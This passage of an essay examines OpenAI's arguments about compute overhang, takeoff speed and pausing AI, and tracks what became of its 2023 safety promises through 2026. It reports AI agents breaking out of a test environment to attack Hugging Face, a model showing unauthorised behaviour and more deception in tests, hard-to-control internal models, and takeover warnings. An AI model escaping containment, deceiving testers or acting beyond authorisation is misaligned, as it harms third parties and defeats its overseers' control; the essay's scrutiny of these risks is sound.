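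Readers also compared two imaginary worlds. In the first, takeoff can be fast whatever companies do and alignment is hard, so acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1 per cent to zero. In the second, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is only tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5 to 50 per cent. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 per cent with acceleration and 3 per cent without it. But this difference comes almost entirely from the assumed 45-point gain in the second world, for which there was no evidence.

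Another reader tried to estimate how much late time a pause takes away for each month of early time it adds. Suppose algorithms and hardware contribute equally to progress, and a six-month pause stops only the work on algorithms. Hardware still improves enough during the pause to provide three months' worth of progress, which developers quickly catch up on afterward. The pause therefore gives people six more months with current AI and takes away three with stronger AI. A company that refuses to pause gives up those six months now for three later. By the inequality in the previous section, refusing is worthwhile only if a late month is worth more than two early ones, even if the plan is certain to work.

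Paul Christiano, who reviewed Altman's draft, thought late time was worth much more than that. He estimated that most of the safety community's work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. He also thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because developers would have used up the easy gains earlier and the world would have had longer to respond. But he believed faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, more than two years before OpenAI's statement. In November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported, Christiano warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

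### Altman's chip plans

If scarce compute keeps takeoff slow, OpenAI should not want to make compute plentiful. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about. Cheaper compute would speed up AI without necessarily helping anyone understand it. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise the full sum, but noted that even 1 per cent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

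Some LessWrong readers defended the plan. One argued that developers would put the new chips to work immediately and learn from the results, whereas the danger would come from letting cheap chips accumulate for decades before anyone tried to build AGI. The same reader added that the new chips would be specialised for existing kinds of AI and might be unable to run a very different, more dangerous kind. Another thought that advancing all technologies together would leave fewer gaps for an AGI to exploit, but later admitted to having perhaps got carried away.

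A critic answered with two thought experiments to argue that speeding up progress does not always slow takeoff and that delay does not always make it faster. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, AGI would arrive the next day, in an extremely fast takeoff. If everyone hibernated for twenty years, takeoff would come later but would be no faster. In the critic's view, people who want a slow takeoff should advance everything except the bottleneck, so if chips are the bottleneck, they should avoid producing more of them.

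The critic had the better argument. Owners of chips already in use can switch them from answering customers' questions to running AI researchers, even though those chips are not an overhang in the strict sense. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the compute from one training run was enough to run 100 million AI researchers. Lovely's objection also counts against Alexander's compute argument, which depends on the same shortage of chips slowing AI down.

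In 2023 Alexander imagined that a company would take some time to go from $100 million projects to $1 billion ones. Lovely later noted that OpenAI had secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. By one estimate, the servers planned for 2026 at a single site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $25–30 billion. Alexander was right that such projects would be easy to notice, but compute has not grown slowly.

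Altman has said little about the overhang since 2023, but a good deal about takeoff. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it had so far been less strange than one might expect. Many people now forecast the short timelines and slow takeoff that OpenAI prefers. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) suspected that many people who expect AGI soon but don't fear it think it will take a very long time to transform the world. She suggested measuring takeoff by how many years' worth of progress at the old human pace would occur each calendar year in fields such as batteries and robotics once AI did all the intellectual work.

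By late 2026 Altman sounded less sure that takeoff would stay slow. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people, to be relaxed as safety measures improve. A week later, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quoted him on AI that improves itself without human help. He was not very confident that this would go well for people, and wanted "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go". In 2023 he had hoped that a small overhang would help keep takeoff slow, but he now wanted governments to slow it deliberately.

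### Alexander on pausing AI

Alexander returned to the overhang in October 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarised a debate about pausing AI among people who all considered it dangerous. This time he used the hardware version of the argument, as a reason against a six-month pause. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and when it ended, companies would rush to use them, replacing gradual progress with one giant jump.

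"Giant" is an exaggeration for such a short pause. If affordable compute doubles every two years, it grows only about 19 per cent in six months. Alexander also reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If they were right, the pause would achieve little and create almost no overhang.

Alexander concluded that he would consider two other kinds of pause. One would last until governments had set up a regulator. The other would start just before AI became dangerous and last as long as the leaders could pause without losing their lead. The race argument also ends with this second kind of pause, so Alexander was willing to accept that part of the strategy he had attributed to OpenAI. He still doubted that alignment researchers needed better models first, though he now mentioned that he had asked only a handful of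 them.

By 2026 Alexander was mainly interested in an agreement between the United States and China. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue published on Astral Codex Ten in March, a supporter proposes that both countries stop training new models while people go on using existing ones, and an opponent keeps answering as if America would be pausing alone. Neither mentions the overhang. When readers complained that the opponent was a caricature, Alexander replied in *Open Thread 427* that good objections existed but real debates had mostly failed to reach them. One reader did raise a relevant objection, that China could use the time to catch up unless the pause also covered chip production, chip factories and research into chipmaking.

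In July, Alexander endorsed a plan that addresses this risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents a scenario he helped write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step, so that better hardware doesn't lead to a sudden jump. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human minds and use AIs at that level to work on alignment for up to ten years. Alexander said one reason not to go too slowly is that chips and algorithms steadily improve, so eventually anyone could train a dangerous AI on modest hardware.

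The long stop in the 2030s would give researchers years with AI that is very capable but not yet overwhelming, as the compute argument was also supposed to do. Plan A would gain those years by having governments control the chips, whereas Alexander's 2023 version relied on doing research quickly at the time. But the plan also slows algorithmic progress, which could leave many improvements for a later AI to discover. Some critics would rather restrict the supply of chips heavily and let research on algorithms continue. One of them estimated that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

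## Were the promises of later caution credible, and what became of them?

OpenAI's promises of later caution will be hardest to keep when they matter most. A company close to AGI will have the most valuable product in its history and rivals a few months behind. Alexander's third condition for giving up time early in AI development to gain time later was that companies racing now would become "model citizens" when the stakes rose. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he gave several reasons to doubt that OpenAI would behave better then than it had so far.

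### Reasons for suspicion

Alexander considered the possibility that OpenAI was an ordinary company with ordinary motives. He also quoted an even more cynical theory from the writer Brian Chau, in which Altman's warnings are advertising. On this theory, nobody believes a company that calls itself exciting and innovative, but a company that confesses its products might become superintelligent and take over the world sounds self-critical, so people conclude that the products must be exciting.

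Alexander wasn't sure whether Chau's theory was too cynical, since OpenAI had talked about safety from its founding in 2015, when it had nothing to sell. It did need to recruit people, though. In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16* (2026), Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that early programmers took significant pay cuts after Altman told recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit. Warnings can be both sincere and useful to a company, so Chau's theory doesn't help much in predicting what OpenAI would do under pressure.

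OpenAI's part in starting a race bothered Alexander more. He wrote that in the early 2010s, people in alignment wanted above all to avoid one. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so they hoped everyone would let it work slowly, without hype, and get everything right. OpenAI's founding ended that hope, and its leaders kept challenging everyone else after Musk left. Alexander thought they had never explained this properly. According to the New Yorker, Altman had persuaded Musk to contribute by arguing that Google, which owned DeepMind, should not be the one to build advanced AI. That argument supports having a second company but doesn't justify its moving so fast.

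After FTX, Alexander also distrusted his own good impressions. When people at an aggressive company were kind and said all the right things, he now wanted to consider that they might be lying, or that they might be less clever than they thought and their plan would get out of control before they reached the good part. He thought many people at FTX had sincerely believed they were working for the greater good. None of this is evidence that OpenAI was dishonest, but honest people can also fail at a plan to race now and be careful later.

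In the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, readers considered whether Altman had come up with his reasons after the fact. One cited his chip plan, which would add to the compute overhang he had warned about. Another noted that OpenAI had postponed GPT-4 partly to reduce acceleration, which is odd for a company that thinks short timelines are safer. OpenAI moved faster in one case and slower in the other, but neither decision followed the argument in Altman's footnote. That makes the argument look more like a justification for OpenAI's decisions than a guide to them, though companies also act inconsistently for more ordinary reasons.

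After Akash shared Alexander's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers took a harder line than Alexander had. One wanted effective altruists to set aside their close ties to the industry and treat AI companies that neglect the risk as the risk itself. Another thought making money was perhaps 80 per cent or more of a company's purpose, and asked why anyone engaged so seriously with its arguments. That reader would use company blogs only to learn what the companies planned and which claims to rebut. Such distrust goes too far when applied to arguments, which people can check whoever makes them, but it is more reasonable for promises, because whether a company will keep one depends on its interests.

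Alexander welcomed the statement anyway, because it gave critics something to enforce. He thought public opinion could hold OpenAI to some of the commitments, and courts perhaps to others, and that other labs might follow its example. His hopeful explanation for the statement, which he called "total guesswork", was that Microsoft had skipped important safety steps when it turned a rough draft of GPT-4 into the Bing chatbot, and that the embarrassment had made OpenAI more willing to listen to alignment researchers. The New Yorker later reported a similar lapse, in which Microsoft launched an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. But it also reported that Altman had not mentioned this to OpenAI's board during many hours of briefing.

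### The assist clause

Alexander looked most closely at OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop racing and help any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander asked who would judge those odds, and who would decide what counted as AGI and which projects qualified.

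The clause names no judge, so in practice OpenAI makes all three decisions. Informed forecasters still disagree about whether AI that can replace the best researchers is likely to arrive in 2027, so a company could honestly pick the estimate that lets it carry on. The definition of AGI is also unsettled. OpenAI's Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it as AI that is generally smarter than humans. A great deal of money once depended on the definition. Willison (2026) traced a separate agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. That agreement appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

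The third question may be the hardest, because OpenAI would have to judge a competitor trustworthy while losing to it, and the clause would never apply if OpenAI found every rival careless.

Alexander proposed that OpenAI, alone or with outside experts, publish firmer plans stating what would trigger its commitments and what it would then do. He compared this to ExxonMobil making a legally binding promise to change its conduct as soon as warming passed 1.5 degrees. A fixed trigger may go off too early or too late, but a company can't quietly change it. Alexander doesn't appear to have published a follow-up when his reminder fell due on 1 March 2024, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any such triggers.

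The clause may already have been weaker than Alexander knew. When Microsoft was about to invest in 2019, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made preserving the clause his top safety demand, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, and concluded that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". According to the New Yorker, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud; Altman says he doesn't remember the exchange. Tech Brew attributes part of this history to the notes of Amodei himself, who now runs a rival company, Anthropic. Even with the veto, OpenAI would still be free to stop competing or to share its research. But when Altman cited the clause in 2023 as part of a structure that gave OpenAI good incentives, he did not mention the veto.

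OpenAI has since stopped emphasising its promise to step aside for another project. Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, and Desmarais noticed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the promise was not among them. Altman instead expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the assist clause, since it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead, but Altman named no condition that would trigger it.

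Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't explain why he left the clause out. One possible reason is that two leading laboratories joining forces would conflict with his first principle, which is to keep power over AI from concentrating in a few hands. The 2018 Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company has neither repeated the promise nor withdrawn it.

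By September 2026, some OpenAI leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, and Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's models first, but OpenAI kept competing. The wording of its promise allows it to reply that Anthropic was no closer to AGI than OpenAI was, or that Anthropic was not careful enough to deserve help.

### The other promises

OpenAI also made promises about audits, compute, profits and control. It had said it would give more detail on audits later in 2023. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, covers the company's October 2023 progress report on voluntary safety commitments it had made that July. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* went further on compute than the statement had, suggesting that developers might agree to limit the annual growth of frontier capabilities and that an international authority should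 inspect the largest projects.

The promises about profits and control conflicted with what investors wanted. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more traditional company with no caps on profits. OpenAI also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan. In May 2025, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* reported that the nonprofit board would keep ultimate control. OpenAI restructured that October, after reaching an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

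| Promise in 2023 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Assist a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Still in the Charter in June 2026, but absent from the April 2026 principles | OpenAI, Altman |
| Independent audits before release, with details later in 2023 | Progress report on voluntary commitments in October 2023 | AGORA |
| Perhaps an agreement to limit the growth of compute | No such agreement; in 2026 Altman defended "buying huge amounts of compute" | Altman |
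| A cap on investors' returns | Removed in the 2025 restructuring | The Fletcher School, Mowshowitz |
| A nonprofit able to override profit-making interests | Nonprofit keeps a 26 per cent stake; all but one of its board members also sit on the company's board | Mowshowitz |

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models, as ARC did with GPT-4, but ARC never had the final version. An independent auditor would need access to the final version and some power to object. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or block proposals in Massachusetts and other states to make outside audits compulsory. Governments have imposed some checks regardless. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework matching its practices to new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). A month later, the Trump administration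 asked to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

The cap would have limited returns only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, and OpenAI dropped it before then. Microsoft's first $1 billion could return at most $100 billion. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, puts Microsoft's stake after the restructuring at 27 per cent, for a total investment of $13.8 billion. At Desmarais's April 2026 valuation of about $800 billion, that stake would be worth some $216 billion, or 16 times the investment, so even a hundredfold cap would not yet have limited it. But AGI could make OpenAI worth far more, and Altman had justified the cap as a way to keep the company from risking a catastrophic release for unlimited profit.

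The nonprofit's power was tested in November 2023, when the board fired Altman. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. Toner and McCauley, who had both reviewed drafts of the 2023 statement, lost their board seats. The board had the legal authority Altman had described, but could not enforce its decision against opposition from employees and investors. Axios thought a repeat was possible in theory but extremely unlikely, because Altman now had much tighter control of the nonprofit board.

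Gioino writes that the nonprofit gave up 74 per cent of its control, but that figure describes ownership, not control. She also reports that OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission in its tax filings, which is weaker evidence than it looks because the 2018 Charter had already stated the mission without that word. A change in the company's legal duties would matter more. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, the old operating agreement put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. That gave Alexander some basis for hoping that courts might enforce the commitments, but the agreement belonged to the structure OpenAI replaced in 2025.

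OpenAI made its most measurable safety promise in July 2023, a few months after the statement, when it pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 per cent. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained, the chief technology officer told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers also believed that OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year. This case is a better test of OpenAI's credibility than the vaguer promises, because OpenAI chose the number and didn't have to wait for AGI to deliver it.

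### Signs of a slowdown in 2026

In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also listed building an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals, and expected AI to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The proposal put no limit on OpenAI until other countries and companies agreed to one.

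OpenAI made a larger sacrifice after an accident in which a swarm of its AI agents broke out of a testing environment and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this incident and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The same day, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause included its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework,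 and its new monitoring required about 20 per cent extra compute, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

This pause is the kind of specific restraint that was missing in 2023. It also partly addresses Alexander's fear that a company would wait for a final proof that never comes, since OpenAI acted on a warning. But the pause applied to training future models, and about two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk.

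Pachocki published his essay three days after that release. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards, and wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce commitments like the Preparedness Framework. He added that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

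Pachocki's best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn called this circular. It isn't circular if a developer can make the defensive systems safe before attackers get equally strong ones, but Pachocki's doubts about alignment make that uncertain. He also wrote that OpenAI concentrates its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He stressed that this didn't mean the whole research community should greatly accelerate. OpenAI thus keeps up a pace that its chief scientist would not choose for the field, and Alexander had doubted that companies in this position would restrain themselves. Kahn reports that by mid-August OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked.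 The company acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

At a staff meeting that month, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026), who cited Bloomberg in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that he also backed independent auditors and shared standards, while saying that pacing AI does not mean stopping innovation. In its policy plans, OpenAI promised to advocate international standards for when development should "slow or stop". Such support commits OpenAI to little until rivals accept, but it does make the company's lobbying against audits harder to defend.

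On 28 September OpenAI confirmed it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) added that tests had found more deception. This is the best evidence that the promised change has begun, because OpenAI gave up a planned October release of a product it could have sold. However, the gap was short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, described safeguards from research to public release and said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

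On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed the limits on superintelligence mentioned earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would have to show that their safeguards work before each step up in capability. This resembles the firm triggers Alexander had asked for, but OpenAI left open both the first threshold and the evidence a developer would need to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal.

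Delaying releases also doesn't stop a company from building stronger models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In 2023 Alexander at least credited OpenAI with not saving up its research in secret, but OpenAI will lose that credit if it keeps its strongest models to itself while training better ones.
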